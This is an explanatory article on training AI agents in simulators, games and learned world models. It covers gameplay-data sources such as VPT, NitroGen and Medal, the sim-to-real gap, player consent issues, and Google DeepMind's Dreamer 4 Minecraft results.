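# Training AI agents in virtual worlds and on the data those worlds produce

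## What a virtual world can supply as training data

A virtual world is any computer-run environment in which an agent or a person acts and sees the results. It may be a video game, a physics simulator, a scene that a neural network draws frame by frame, or a mock copy of an airline's booking system. AI researchers have worked with such environments since the 1950s, when most were board games. Atari games, three-dimensional and multiplayer games, and open-world games such as Minecraft came later. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) summarizes this history as background to its own game-playing agent. Developers now also train robots and language models in virtual worlds, and they train further models on the data these worlds produce.

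Developers train agents in virtual worlds mainly because acting in the real world is slow. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) argues that many agents are limited by how long it takes to act and observe the result. A robot runs no faster than real time, a single step in machine-learning engineering (training a model) can take days, and checking a scientific result can take months. Simulation can be much faster. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) cites reported speedups of 100 to 1,000 times for Isaac Gym, a simulator that keeps physics and training on one graphics processor, over pipelines that simulate on an ordinary processor. It also says that four-legged robots learn to walk in Isaac Gym within minutes. Simulation is safer too, because a simulated fall breaks no hardware and an agent practising on a mock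 bank account cannot move anyone's money. Developers can also stage rare events, such as a slipping grasp, as often as they need. The labels are exact because a program that draws a cup already stores the cup's position.

### A robot, a kitchen and a cup

Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup from a kitchen counter. The agent is the system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it, here the robot's control software. The environment is the kitchen and anyone in it. At each moment the environment has a state, which includes everything that affects what happens next, including where the cup is, how heavy and slippery it is, and how far the robot's arm extends. The agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image and some joint readings. If a kettle hides the cup, the cup is still part of the state but is missing from the observation. An action is anything the agent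 can do at that moment, such as a motor command for the robot, a key press for an agent in a computer game, or a tool call for a language model working in software.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this loop as two probability distributions:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e), \qquad o_t \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, e)$$

The next state $s_{t+1}$ depends on the current state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the particular environment $e$, such as a specific kitchen. The observation $o_t$ depends on $s_t$ and $e$. This setup is a partially observable Markov decision process.

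A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to turn observations into actions. Zhu writes it as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, the probability of action $a_t$ given the task $g$ and the history $h_t$ of all observations and actions so far. The history lets a robot reach for the cup even if the kettle now blocks its view, as long as its camera saw the cup earlier. The reward is a number that scores what happened, such as 1 if the cup arrives in the person's hand and 0 if it does not. A program or model called the reward checker assigns this number. It must be designed carefully, because a checker that tests only whether the cup ends up near the person would also reward throwing it. A rollout is one run of a policy in an environment, recorded as observations, actions and rewards.

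### Three things that go by the name of simulation data

Along with each image of the kitchen, a simulator can export labels that give the ground-truth state: the cup's exact coordinates, its outline, its distance from the camera and the forces at each fingertip. These labelled images can train a network to find cups, but they cannot by themselves train it to fetch one, because they contain no decisions. A real robot also has no access to the true coordinates, so a policy that received them in training will have to work without them in a real kitchen. *Physical AI* therefore recommends tagging every field as simulator state, rendered observation or inferred quantity.

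Recordings of people playing contain their decisions if someone logged the controls. An action label is the record of the key press, control signal or command that produced a change on screen. Zhu points out that a recording with action labels can train a policy, which predicts the action from the history and the task, or a world model, a learned model that predicts the environment's next observation from the history and the action. Video from the web can still train a model to predict the next frame from earlier ones, but it has no action labels, so a video of a cup being lifted doesn't include the command that lifted it.

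An agent can generate its own training data through rollouts. These include situations that a competent human player seldom gets into, such as a cup lying on its side after a clumsy grasp, and they record how the agent responded. But an agent that keeps repeating what it already does well can produce many rollouts that contain very little new information.

A count of "demonstrations" can hide how many were recorded from humans and how many were generated from those recordings. *Physical AI* describes MimicGen, a system that cuts human demonstrations into segments, shifts the segments to fit new object positions, and keeps the recombined versions that succeed in simulation. MimicGen turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000. Policies trained on the generated demonstrations did about as well as policies trained on additional human ones, so the method can reduce the human work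 needed. But the generated demonstrations contain no strategies that were missing from the original 200, and they contain few failures because the system discards failed attempts.

### Four kinds of virtual world

The data a developer can get depends on the world. Physics simulators compute motion from equations for mass, friction and contact, and game engines are the software on which games are built and run. A developer who controls the code of either can read out the full state at every step, restore a saved moment exactly, and replay the same grasp on a more slippery cup to test whether friction made the difference. The result describes the simulation, and it can be applied to real cups only after somebody has checked the simulated friction against measurements.

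Commercial games offer richer worlds than research environments, but they generally don't expose the true positions of objects, which the SIMA Team used to test success in research environments. The SIMA 2 agent trained in commercial games such as No Man's Sky, Valheim and Satisfactory, using the same interface as a human player. It received video frames and sent keyboard and mouse commands. To score tasks in these games, the team wrote programs that read on-screen text and pixel colours. When no such program would work, five human raters judged each video, so tasks without a detectable on-screen sign of success are expensive to score.

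Worlds generated by a learned model don't need hand-written rules. Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, takes a text description and produces a navigable scene in real time, generating each frame from earlier frames and the user's actions. It keeps no table of object positions, so there is no ground-truth state to export. It also provides no reward. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* explains that Genie 3 has no information about an agent's goal and only simulates what follows from the agent's actions, so another model or a person has to judge the outcome. The limitations Google DeepMind (2025) listed when announcing the system include a narrow range of actions, sessions of a few minutes, and, most important for anyone hoping to learn about conduct from such worlds, difficulty in modelling several independent agents in one place.

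Some virtual worlds are mock software systems with no scenery. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 1,000 of them, with 10,000 tasks, in areas such as shopping, travel and finance. (In the title, "world model" means ordinary program code, not a learned predictor.) The terms from the cup example still apply. The database is the state, a tool call is an action, and the tool's response is the observation. To set the reward, code compares the database before and after the run, and a language model makes the final decision. Wang and colleagues argue that real services would be poor places to train because many have no public interface for programs and training needs thousands of stable interactions. *Agent-World* (2026) takes a similar approach but fills its databases with material mined from the web.

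| Virtual world | Ground-truth state | Action labels | Rewards | Other people | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator or game engine | Complete, at every step | Exact | Code that tests the state | Scripted figures, if any | Effects nobody modelled, such as wear or a sagging battery |
| Commercial game | Usually hidden | Only if someone logs the controls | On-screen text or human raters | Real players | Real physics, and stakes outside the game |
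| World generated by a learned model | None to inspect | The inputs given to the model | None built in | Poorly modelled | Long sessions, reliable physics, many kinds of action |
| Mock software | Complete, in the database | Every tool call | Code checks, often with a model as judge | None, unless a language model plays the user | Real customers, and often logins and screen layouts |

### Learning from examples and learning from scores

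Imitation learning fits a policy to decisions that somebody else has made. In its plainest form, behaviour cloning, the developer has a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of histories, tasks and demonstrated actions, and looks for the network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(h_t,\, g,\, a_t)\, \in\, \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid h_t, g)$$

Under this formula, training adjusts the network to give the highest possible probability to the demonstrators' actions in the situations where they took them. The formula contains no term for success, so if the demonstrators knock over the sugar on the way to the cup, a policy that does the same scores well. A subtler problem is that the training situations come from the demonstrators, whereas the robot must act in situations that its own actions create. A reach that goes slightly wide puts the arm where no demonstrator's arm ever was,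 the next action is worse, and the errors compound. *Physical AI* cites the standard bound on this effect. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, and the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the demonstrators' own situations, then its total penalty over $T$ steps can exceed theirs by an amount that grows as $T^2\epsilon$, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the excess in the worst case.

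Reinforcement learning drops the demonstrator and keeps the score. The agent tries things, the reward checker grades them, and training makes the better-graded behaviour more likely. Written for an agent that must cope with many environments $e$ and tasks $g$, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{e,g}\left[\, \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_g(s_t, a_t) \right] \right]$$

The objective is to find the policy that collects the most total reward over a run, averaged across the kitchens and errands the agent may meet and the accidents that may happen in each. This objective doesn't limit the agent to human ability, so it can outperform any demonstrator or succeed by means no demonstrator would have used. The method requires a great many attempts and a reward that measures the right thing. Developers often combine it with learning from human demonstrations. The SIMA Team first trained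 its agent mainly on recorded human play, then had it practise on tasks that each came with a starting state, an instruction and a function to verify success.

### The reality gap

Both methods meet the same problem when the agent leaves the virtual world. Write $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy in the simulated kitchen and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ for the same quantity in the real one. Reinforcement learning in the simulator looks for

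$$\pi_{\text{sim}} = \arg\max_{\pi} J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$$

but the robot's owner cares about $J_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{sim}})$. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call the distance between the two scores of a policy its performance gap:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

That number results from the reality gap, the differences between the virtual world and the real setting that make a policy behave or score differently in the two. These can be differences in how the state changes or in what the sensors report, and *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) also includes differences in actions and rewards. A small performance gap is not enough to recommend a policy, because a robot that never moves scores zero in both kitchens and so has no gap. Anyone judging a claim of successful transfer should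 also ask for the score in the real setting.

Suppose a policy's simulated and real scores differ by at most $\delta$, and that this holds for every policy the robot could follow. Then the policy that scores best in simulation will score at most $2\delta$ less in the real kitchen than the best policy there, since the simulator may overrate the chosen policy by $\delta$ and underrate the best one by $\delta$. This bound depends on the limit holding for every policy, but developers measure the gap for only a handful, while training searches through a vast number and favours any whose simulated score is too high. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation just by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. If simulated fingers can sink a little way into a simulated cup, training may well settle on a grip that depends on it.

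A simulator that models people inaccurately has a reality gap, just as one that models friction inaccurately does. Suppose two people are talking in a kitchen, between the robot and the counter. If the simulated people never object, the robot can take the shortest path, straight between them, without penalty. In a real kitchen, that path may breach a social norm, a shared rule of conduct that people sustain by their expectations of one another and often by disapproval. Aljalbout and colleagues include human behaviour among the sources of the gap because simulators usually reduce people to predefined movements and basic reactions, and they note that a policy could exploit this inaccuracy.

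For agents that work in software, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how simulated users differ from real people. It uses τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline and retail customers, and compares 31 user simulators (language models that play the customer) with 451 people across 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the outset, seldom showed real uncertainty, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated customers than with people. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports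 a large gap, for 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. However, the human participants in the τ-bench comparison were paid crowd workers playing customers from written instructions, with no real flight or purchase at stake.

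## Collecting data from game engines and recorded play

The code of a commercial game is closed, so researchers have to get ground-truth labels from it indirectly. In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) did this by intercepting what Grand Theft Auto V, an open-world game set in a modern city, sent to the graphics card.

They wanted labels for semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. Drawing these labels by hand had taken about 60 minutes per image for CamVid, a small set of street scenes, and 90 minutes for Cityscapes, a larger set.

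### Exporting labels from a closed game

To draw a frame, a game sends the graphics card meshes (the shapes of things), textures (the images that cover them) and shaders (small programs that compute how a surface looks). Richter and colleagues placed a piece of software between the game and the card. It posed as the graphics library and recorded everything needed to redraw every 40th frame. The rest of the work went as follows:

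1. They computed a fingerprint of each mesh, texture and shader from its contents, so that the same car door kept the same identity the next time the game started.
2. They drew each frame a second time with their own shader, which wrote these identities into the pixels in place of colours.
3. They grouped pixels with the same combination of mesh, texture and shader into patches. A patch almost always lies within one type of object, so nobody had to trace outlines.
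4. A person clicked on a patch and chose its class, and the software copied the label to every matching patch in every other image. It also picked up rules along the way, for instance that a certain mesh appears only on cars.

When the annotator reached them, 98.7% of the frames were already more than 90% labelled. The annotator spent 49 hours on the whole set of 24,966 images, or about 7 seconds per image. Extracting the data took another 30 seconds or so of computer time per frame, some 208 hours in total.

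Richter and colleagues then mixed the game images with real ones and measured accuracy by mean intersection over union. For each class, this measure divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and the correct regions by the number in either, then averages the results over all classes. A network trained on CamVid's 367 real training images scored 65.0 out of 100, and adding the game images raised the score to 68.9. The game images plus a third of the real ones scored 65.2, slightly better than all the real ones alone. The game images alone scored only 43.6, so they could replace much of the hand labelling but not all of it.

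On KITTI, another set of street scenes, with just 100 training images, the score rose from 59.0 to 61.6. The entire gain came from pedestrians, whose score rose from 1.0 to 29.7. The other ten classes combined got slightly worse, and cyclists fell from 27.9 to 22.6. The game images had filled a gap in a very small dataset. These results are old, and a buyer can't use them to predict what the same images would add to a current vision model.

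### Why video without action labels is a weaker source

Behaviour cloning needs a record of what the player pressed, but the labels from Grand Theft Auto V identify only what is in the picture. Most gameplay video on the web also lacks action labels, and the actions can't be fully determined from the frames alone. A key press may have no visible effect, and the same camera turn can come from a large mouse movement at low sensitivity or a small one at high sensitivity.

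An agent can learn from unlabelled video by trying things until its own results resemble what the video shows. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) points out that such methods generally depend on the agent exploring well, since it can't match a result it never produces. The paper's example is Minecraft, where a player already facing a tree needs 60 consecutive attack actions to collect one log. An agent that attacks at random half the time would manage this with probability $(1/2)^{60}$, less than one in a billion billion.

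### Inferring the missing actions

Baker and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, recovered the actions with an inverse dynamics model, a network that looks at a video and infers which action produced each change. Other researchers had used such models before, on much less data. The OpenAI method runs in five steps:

1. Record a small labelled set. Contractors played Minecraft normally while software logged their key presses and mouse movements.
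2. Train the inverse dynamics model on these recordings. The best version used 1,962 hours.
3. Collect unlabelled video. Web searches gave about 270,000 hours, and a filter cut this to about 70,000 by removing footage with logos or a player's face on screen and footage from other game modes.
4. Run the inverse dynamics model over the 70,000 hours to give every frame an estimated action.
5. Train a policy by behaviour cloning on the estimated actions.

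With $\hat{a}_t$ for the estimated action at time $t$ in a video of $T$ frames, steps 4 and 5 are

$$\hat{a}_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(\cdot \mid o_1, \dots, o_T), \qquad \max_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_{\theta}(\hat{a}_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

The inverse dynamics model uses all the frames up to $o_T$, including those after the action, whereas the policy uses only the frames up to $o_t$. This is why the inverse dynamics model can learn from a small labelled set. If a block of wood breaks in the next second of video, the player was almost certainly holding down the attack button. The policy must predict whether a player standing near a tree will chop it or walk past. When Baker and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same contractor data, the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much as the policy.

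Baker and colleagues tested the inverse dynamics model on contractors' recordings that they had kept out of training. It got 90.6% of key presses right and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements, but strangers on the web may play differently from the contractors. The policy trained on web video began to get worse at predicting the contractors' actions after seven passes through the data, perhaps because the style of play was different or because the videos looked different. Anyone who buys labels made this way should ask how accurate they are on footage similar to what is being sold. Measuring that requires logging the true inputs for at least a sample of such footage.

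Before any further training, the resulting policy could chop trees, swim and hunt animals, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with the contractors' 5.44. Further training with reinforcement learning produced an agent that could make diamond tools, which takes a proficient person more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. Reinforcement learning from scratch failed even on much simpler tasks, so imitating web video had taught the agent behaviour it could not have found by chance.

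### Reading the actions off the screen

Some players run software that draws a gamepad in a corner of the screen and lights up each button as they press it. The habit spread from speedrunners, who compete to finish games quickly. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), a project led by NVIDIA, collected 71,000 hours of public videos with such overlays and trained a network to read players' actions from them, instead of inferring the actions with an inverse dynamics model.

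The team first located the gamepad in each video by comparing 25 sampled frames with about 300 pictures of common controllers. A network then inferred the button and joystick states from pairs of consecutive frames. To train this network, the team pasted controllers in random positions onto game footage, which gave 8 million frames with known button and joystick states. Tested against logged inputs from six games, the network got 96% of button states right and explained 84% of the variation in joystick position. Before training the policy, the team masked the gamepad in every video, because the policy would otherwise have learned to copy the inputs shown on it.

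Magne and colleagues kept only segments in which the player was pressing something at least half the time, because a model trained on all the footage did nothing too often. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games, but it also removed a lot of waiting, which is sometimes a deliberate choice. The hours are spread unevenly across the games. Fifteen games have over 1,000 hours each, or at least 15,000 in total, while only 846 have more than one hour. Most of the data comes from action games played with a gamepad, and strategy games are scarce.

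NitroGen's best-known result is a relative improvement of "up to 52%" on unseen games. The team trained NitroGen on everything except one game, then trained two copies of the same network on 30 hours of that game with equal computing budgets. One copy started from NitroGen's weights and the other from scratch. In a 3D action role-playing game, the copy that started from NitroGen's weights did 52% better on combat tasks, 25% better on navigation and 5% better on tasks peculiar to that game. Averaged over different amounts of training data, the improvement was 25% in this game and 10% in the only other game tested, a dungeon crawler seen from above at an angle.

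The 52% improvement is relative, so if the copy trained from scratch won 25 fights out of 100, the other copy would have won 38. Both copies also trained on the game for 30 hours before the test, so it was not a held-out environment, meaning one that a developer uses only for testing. The experiment supports the claim that broad imitation gives a policy a useful head start in a new game, mostly with skills that many games share.

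### The trade in gameplay data

Medal, an app players use to save short clips of their games, has the most talked-about collection of recorded play. Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026) reports that the app has more than 17 million monthly players. Medal's sister company, General Intuition, trains agents and world models on the clips. According to The Next Web's *General Intuition is raising $300 million to train AI agents*, OpenAI reportedly offered $500 million for Medal in late 2024, but its founder, Pim de Witte, turned the offer down.

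De Witte now runs General Intuition, which raised $320 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $2.3 billion (GamesBeat, *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*). In September it raised another $220 million at a valuation of $6.2 billion, bringing its total to more than $650 million (Takahashi, 2026, *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models*).

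These sums reflect what investors expect, not how well the models work. De Witte has said, in a LinkedIn post and an interview, that the leading models in robotics and world modelling have trained on less than 1% of the action data available to his company, and that his company's models have transferred to physical robots. The company's research founders published well-regarded work on world models before founding it, but that work doesn't show what the Medal clips add.

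It isn't clear what the clips' action labels contain. Medal says they are semantic descriptions such as "Player moved forward", not raw key presses. Yet de Witte, quoted in PocketGamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation* (2026), says the company trains on "vision & controller actions". Medal also lists controller overlays among its data, which may explain the difference. The difference matters to a buyer because a policy has to output a particular joystick position at a particular moment, and a label like "Player moved forward" doesn't specify one.

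Two younger companies that sell licensed data have achieved less so far. Worldmodeldata, a start-up in Cambridge, England, raised £7 million in July 2026. It licenses footage and engine data from games built on the widely used Unreal and Unity engines, and packages the video, the player's inputs and the 3D state together. It had signed no customer contracts at the time (Dina, 2026, *Worldmodeldata raises £7M to train AI on video games*). UKTN's *Worldmodeldata raises £7m to accelerate gaming data for AI training* (2026) mentions a million hours, which is a target for the end of 2026. Origin Lab raised $8 million in May 2026 to license game worlds directly from publishers and prepare them for AI developers (Chowdhry, 2026, *Origin Lab*).

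Microsoft did not need to buy gameplay data to train Muse, a model that generates both a game's visuals and the controller inputs. It used recorded matches from Bleeding Edge, a four-against-four fighting game that it owns and that few people played. Microsoft described Muse in the journal *Nature* and released its weights with sample data, so outsiders can test it. Engadget's *Microsoft trained an AI model on a game no one played* reports that Muse generates images of 300 by 180 pixels at about 10 frames per second, and that when somebody pasted a power-up into a scene as a test, the generated player reacted to it. Muse shows that recordings of one game can train a model of that game, a much smaller claim than General Intuition makes for its clips.

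### What a buyer has to choose

Licensed data can include the engine's record of the 3D state, which scraped video never contains. Its origin is also known, and the supplier can answer questions about it. Scraped video is cheaper and far more varied (NitroGen covers a thousand games), but the buyer has to recover the actions and takes on the legal risk. A sensible test before paying for either is to train the same small model on a sample of each and compare the results on the intended task.

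The recording should show what the player saw when deciding, even if the game's camera sits behind the character. People in the trade call this first-person footage, as opposed to a spectator's view. Baker and colleagues and the NitroGen team trained working policies on public videos, many of which show the player's own screen, although The Next Web classes YouTube and Twitch as spectator footage. A tournament broadcast, however, switches between competitors and may show a fight from an angle that neither of them had. Pairing broadcast footage with a competitor's key presses would teach a policy to react to things the competitor never saw.

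Human players are expensive to record, while bots can play all night with perfect logs. But bots repeat the strategies their programmers gave them, and many also read the game's internal state, which includes the positions of hidden opponents. De Witte complains to GamesBeat that this spoils games for people who play against bots. It also spoils training data, because a policy trained on images can't learn why a bot turned towards an enemy behind a wall when the images show only the wall.

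The last choice is how long the recordings should be. NitroGen's source videos average 1 hour 50 minutes, long enough to show a player searching for a key as well as opening the door. A clip of a few seconds usually shows only the door being opened. That may be enough to teach aiming or steering, but an agent that has to plan needs the earlier play that the player cut out.

### How highlight clips bias a dataset

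People save clips because something happened, and this distorts a dataset even if every clip in it is genuine. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of attempts at something succeed, and that players save a fraction $c_s$ of the successes and $c_f$ of the failures. The success rate in the clips is then

$$\frac{p\,c_s}{p\,c_s + (1-p)\,c_f}$$

which equals $p$ only if players save both equally often (or if attempts always succeed or always fail).

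In a hypothetical game, players reach a guarded doorway 2,000 times. Half the time they rush it, and half the time they wait for the guard to leave. Successful rushes make good clips, so players save recordings of 10% of them and 1% of all other attempts. The pattern is plausible, though the numbers are invented.

| | Attempts | Successes | Success rate in play | Clips of successes | Clips of failures | Success rate in clips |
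|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| Wait | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 6 | 4 | 60% |

Waiting works three times as often as rushing in actual play, but the clips make rushing look like the better choice. A policy that imitated the clips would rush 74% of the time (28 of the 38 clips), although the players rushed only half the time. A world model trained on the clips would predict that a rush usually succeeds, and an agent that practised inside it would learn to rely on rushing.

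If the developer knows how often players save each kind of moment, it can correct the bias by weighting each clip by one divided by that rate. The 20 successful rushes then count as 200 and the 8 failed ones as 800, which restores the true success rate of 20%. To learn the rates, someone has to record a sample of complete sessions. Weighting cannot correct the bias if players save no failures, because there are no clips of failures to weight.

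GamesBeat asked de Witte whether Medal's data leans towards victories. He called this a shallow criticism, said the company has access to all sorts of data, including action data from games, and argued that it is better to start with a very large dataset than a small one. But a larger dataset would not fix this problem, because the success rate in the table would still be 71% with a million times as many clips. Records of unclipped play would help, but Medal says its models use uploaded clips and controller overlays. Medal also plans a feature that saves clips automatically by learning from the moments people already save, so those clips would have the same bias.

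### Consent and rights

Using a gameplay recording can harm several parties. The publisher owns the game's imagery, the player made the recording, and other people may be seen or heard in it. Permission from one of them doesn't count as permission from the others.

Publishers' terms depend on how the material is used. Richter and colleagues noted that the publisher of Grand Theft Auto V allowed non-commercial use of footage, on conditions such as not giving away the plot. That permission would not cover training a commercial product on the same images. For Muse, Microsoft relied on the licence agreement that players of Bleeding Edge accepted. Engadget reports that the agreement allowed the company to record games played online. This was weak consent, because players had to accept the clause in order to play, and few can have guessed that their matches would one day train a generative model.

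Medal has a separate setting called "AI Research and Development". Under Medal's *Opt-Out of AI Training*, the company may use uploaded clips and their metadata while this setting is on, and players who object have to switch it off. Medal tells players that they own their data and that opting out removes their past data. It does not mention models already trained on that data, and deleting a clip from a dataset does not remove its influence from a trained model. Sacra's *Consent Shifts Threaten Data Moat*, an investment analyst's reading of Medal's privacy policy, concludes that General Intuition's data supply depends on players continuing to consent, so stricter rules could reduce the data it may use.

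A regulator has already objected to a similar default elsewhere in gaming. In August 2026 Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming site, announced that it would let Amazon train generative models on streamers' content unless they opted out. 404 Media's *Twitch is Mining Peoples' Streams to Train Amazon's AI* reports that the opt-out switch was at the bottom of the security settings page. Opting out applies only to future training, and Twitch's chief product officer said he didn't know whether Amazon had already used any of the content, according to tbreak's *Twitch Admits Nobody Would Opt In to AI Training*.

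Malwarebytes' *Twitch wants your content for Amazon AI training* quotes the response of the Dutch data protection authority (AP). The AP says streams are personal data because they reveal a player's face, voice and name, and often a bedroom. It also says users lose control because nobody can simply remove the data once Amazon's AI systems have stored it. Here the AP is warning about the practice, not finding that Amazon broke the law. Its reasoning would apply to any gameplay clip with webcam video or voice audio, but much less to a silent recording of the game alone.

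Medal's and Twitch's settings do little to protect the other people in a match. Medal's setting applies to the account that uploaded the clip. The clip can still go into the dataset even if a teammate whose voice is on the recording has switched off AI training in their own account or has never heard of Medal.

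## Generating training worlds with a learned model

A developer can train a world model to simulate a game, using recordings of what players saw and pressed. An agent can then practise inside the model without playing the game itself, but it also learns from the model's mistakes.

### From frames and actions to the next frame

An action-conditioned world model gives a probability for each possible next frame, based on recent frames and actions:

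$$p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{t-C+1}, \dots, o_t,\; a_{t-C+1}, \dots, a_t)$$

The observations $o_t$ are now video frames, and $C$ is the context length, the number of past frames the model can use. The model needs probabilities because the same past can lead to different futures. A closed door may hide a corridor or a cupboard, and a network that had to give one answer would blend the two into a blur. (Language models can do the same job for software, predicting a program's next response instead of a frame.)

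Training takes four steps:

1. A network called a tokenizer compresses each frame into a shorter list of numbers.
2. The developer lines up the compressed frames with the logged actions in the order they happened.
3. A second network, the dynamics model, receives a stretch of this history and predicts the next compressed frame.
4. Training compares the prediction with the frame that really came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

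To run the finished model, the developer gives it a starting image. A player or policy chooses an action, the dynamics model draws a next frame from its distribution, and the tokenizer turns that frame back into pixels. The new frame then joins the history, and the cycle repeats. Writing $\hat{o}$ for a generated frame, and leaving out the limit on context for simplicity, the probability of a whole generated video is

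$$p_\theta(\hat{o}_2, \dots, \hat{o}_T \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{T-1}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} p_\theta(\hat{o}_{t+1} \mid o_1, \hat{o}_2, \dots, \hat{o}_t,\; a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

In ordinary training, the model predicts each frame from earlier frames of a real recording. When the model runs, every frame after the first is its own output, so any flaw in one frame becomes part of the input for the next.

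### How Dreamer 4 works

Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent from Google DeepMind, is the clearest demonstration that an agent can learn a long task this way. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of contractor recordings that OpenAI collected for VPT, which include the players' actual key presses and mouse movements. The agent never acted in Minecraft during training.

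The tokenizer turns each frame of 640 by 360 pixels into 8,192 numbers, about one eighty-fourth of the original 691,200 colour values. The dynamics model generates the next frame by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. In training, the researchers mix a real compressed frame $z_1$ with noise $z_0$,

$$\tilde{z} = (1-\tau)\,z_0 + \tau z_1$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean frame), and the network learns to recover $z_1$ from the mixture, the history and the actions.

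Each step of noise removal takes one pass through the network, so using many steps per frame makes a world too slow to practise in. With 64 steps per frame, an early version produced 0.8 frames a second on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Cutting the steps to four raised the speed to 9.1 frames a second but made the video much worse. Its Fréchet video distance, a measure of how much generated videos differ statistically from real ones, rose from 306 to 875.

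Hafner and colleagues recovered most of the loss by telling the network how large a step to take and training it to reach in one large step the point it would reach in two half-sized ones. This cut the distance to 329. Further changes to the training objective and architecture cut it to 57, with the model generating 21.4 frames a second, slightly faster than Minecraft's 20. One of the most useful changes was to have the network predict the clean frame instead of the direction from noise to frame. Without this change, the finished design had a distance of 124. The researchers suspect that predicting the direction produces fine-grained errors that build up over a long video.

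The agent then learns in two further phases. In the first, the researchers add small output networks to the world model to predict the player's action and the reward for one of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. The rewards come from game events saved with the recordings. At this point, the policy is trained by ordinary behaviour cloning.

Half of the training sequences in this phase show somebody completing one of the tasks, and the policy learns only from these. The frame-prediction loss excludes them and uses only sequences drawn evenly from the whole dataset, because a world model trained mainly on successes would predict success too often. The researchers call such predictions "optimistic generations".

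The last phase is reinforcement learning inside the model, which the researchers call imagination training. Each practice run starts from a moment in the recordings. The policy chooses actions, the world model generates the frames that follow, and the reward network scores them. A further network, the value network, estimates how much reward is still to come after the run stops, so a run can be shorter than the task. For each generated moment, the researchers compare the reward estimated with hindsight with the value network's forecast. Moments that turned out at least as well as forecast go into a set $\mathcal{D}^+$ and the others into $\mathcal{D}^-$. Training then minimizes

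$$0.5\, L^- \;-\; 0.5\, L^+ \;+\; 0.3\, K$$

where $L^-$ is the average log-probability that the policy gives to the actions it took in $\mathcal{D}^-$, and $L^+$ is the same average for $\mathcal{D}^+$. The first term makes disappointing actions less likely, and the second makes successful ones more likely. The third is a penalty. $K$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's action probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the behaviour-cloned policy. The world model itself stays frozen throughout.

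### What Dreamer 4 achieved

The test took place in the real game. In each of 1,000 episodes the agent started with nothing in a random Minecraft world and had 60 minutes to find a diamond, which takes an experienced human player about 20 minutes. Dreamer 4 succeeded in 0.7% of episodes, or seven times. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4%. The earlier steps towards a diamond give a better basis for comparison, and Hafner and colleagues report these percentages of episodes:

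| Agent | Stick | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's VPT, without reinforcement learning | 52.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Behaviour cloning from scratch | 95.0 | 86.5 | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Behaviour cloning from Gemma 3, a vision-language model | 97.7 | 94.1 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Behaviour cloning from the world model | 98.9 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
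| Dreamer 4, with practice in the world model | 98.7 | 96.6 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The last two rows show the effect of practice inside the model. Practice made no clear difference to the easy items, but it raised the rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0%, and only the agent that had practised found diamonds. Starting behaviour cloning from the world model's weights instead of from scratch produced an even larger gain, raising the iron pickaxe rate from 0.6% to 16.9%. Learning to predict video evidently taught the network things useful for acting, although the world model had also trained on the full set of recordings, while the agent built from scratch had only the relevant part.

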